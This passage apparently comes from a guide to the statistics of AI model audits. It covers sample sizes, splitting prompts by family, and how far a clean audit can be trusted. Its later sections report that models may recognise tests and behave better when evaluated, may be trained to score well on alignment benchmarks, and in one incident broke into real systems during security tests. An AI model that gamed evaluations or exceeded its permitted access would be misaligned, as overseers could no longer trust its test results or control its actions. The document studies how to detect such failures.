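where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates in the two groups. The value of *z*_α depends on the significance level and *z*_β on the power, the chance of confirming a real difference. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, *z*_α is 1.96. For 80% power, *z*_β is 0.84. With rates of 15% and 5%, the formula gives about 140 responses per group.

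If the auditor has 40 hypotheses, a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level for each test to 0.125% and raises *z*_α to 3.23. The table shows the effect of this correction if every hypothesis needs its own two groups.

| Plan | Responses per group | Total responses |
|---|---|---|
| Test one hypothesis | 140 | 280 |
| Test all 40 with a correction | 290 | 23,200 |
| Test the best 5 on new prompts with a correction | 205 | 2,050 |

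Testing only the five most promising hypotheses takes far fewer responses, but the auditor must first find them. Screening all 40 with 50 responses per group would take another 4,000 responses and would miss a real gap of 10 points about one time in five. The auditor can correct for five tests instead of 40 only if the final test uses new prompts.

Confirming a hypothesis with an imperfect judge would take more responses. If the judge caught 95% of the failures and wrongly flagged 3% of the good answers in both groups, testing one hypothesis would take about 195 responses per group instead of 140. Rare behaviour requires still more, with about 765 per group needed to distinguish a 3% rate from a 1% rate, even with a perfect judge. JANUS had far fewer examples, so it could reliably confirm only very large gaps.

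All these figures assume that the responses are independent, but answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. With *m* answers per prompt, the auditor can estimate the effective number of responses by dividing the total by

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same prompt. If ρ is 0.3, 140 answers from 14 prompts provide only about as much information as 38 independent ones. One answer to each of 140 unrelated prompts would avoid this loss.

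### Splitting prompts without separating near-copies

Held-out prompts are a poor test of a hypothesis if they are nearly the same as the prompts that suggested it. Suppose a language model rewords each of 40 original prompts in ten ways, and the auditor randomly assigns the 400 versions to a discovery set and a held-out set. The chance that all ten versions of a prompt land in the same set is 1 in 512, so almost every original prompt will have versions in both sets. A quirk of one prompt about a grandmother's funeral could then be mistaken for a general weakness with bereavement.

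To avoid this, the auditor can split families of prompts instead of individual prompts:

1. Record where each prompt came from. A rewording belongs to the same family as its original, and so does a follow-up that a search program wrote after seeing the original fail.
2. Look for near-copies in different families, for example by comparing shared phrases or embeddings, and merge those families. If A matches B and B matches C, all three belong together.
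3. Randomly assign whole families to the discovery set or the held-out set.
4. Write the hypotheses and finish the judge's rubric using only the discovery set.
5. Run the held-out prompts once and treat each family as a unit in the analysis, for example by comparing average failure rates per family.

With 40 families, this gives 20 on each side, which may be too few to confirm a moderate gap. Adding more versions of the same prompts would not help much, so the auditor should write new families.

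Two prompts that differ only in the property being tested should stay in the same family. If the hypothesis is about bereavement, a prompt that mentions a bereavement and its counterpart that doesn't should both go into the held-out set so that the auditor can compare them directly.

Splitting by family doesn't remove traits that all the prompts share. If one language model wrote them all, they may be unusually polite or well organised. Some held-out prompts should come from another source, ideally real conversations.

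### What a clean audit shows

An audit that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found a problem that was there. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden failure. If an audit that detects such failures 90% of the time finds nothing, that chance falls to 1.1%. If the audit detects them only 35.5% of the time, as the AuditBench agent did by conversation alone, the chance falls to 6.7%.

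The same issue arose in a review of a real safety assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that conflict with what a model's developers intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

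One can therefore accept that the current risk is low without putting much trust in the tests. But this conclusion depends on the current model's limited abilities, so it may not hold for a more capable model, even one that gets the same clean results.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but they say that Anthropic made no redactions and that they didn't change their conclusions.

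Anthropic lists two limitations familiar from slice discovery or simulated audits. First, some misalignment may appear only in certain contexts and be harder to find than expected. If a model misbehaves every time but only on one prompt in 1,000, an audit with 300 varied prompts will miss it 74% of the time. Second, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which isn't a concern with an ordinary image classifier. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they noticed they were being evaluated. Only better training should also improve behaviour in real use.

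A model can also get good results because its training was aimed at the tests. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has just taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. New prompts from an independent auditor would help, although a model might still recognise the style of a test.

An audit can miss a failure if it leaves out the data where the failure occurred. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. The company later discovered that the scan had left out some transcripts from tests with internet access, and these contained a fourth incident.

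Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This second search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four is encouraging, but a sample of four is compatible with a detection rate as low as 40%. Anthropic also knew about these incidents when it designed the search.

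Auditors can measure the detection rate better by mixing transcripts with known failures into the ones under review, without telling the reviewers which they are. The measured rate will apply to an unknown failure only if that failure is about as easy to notice as the known ones.
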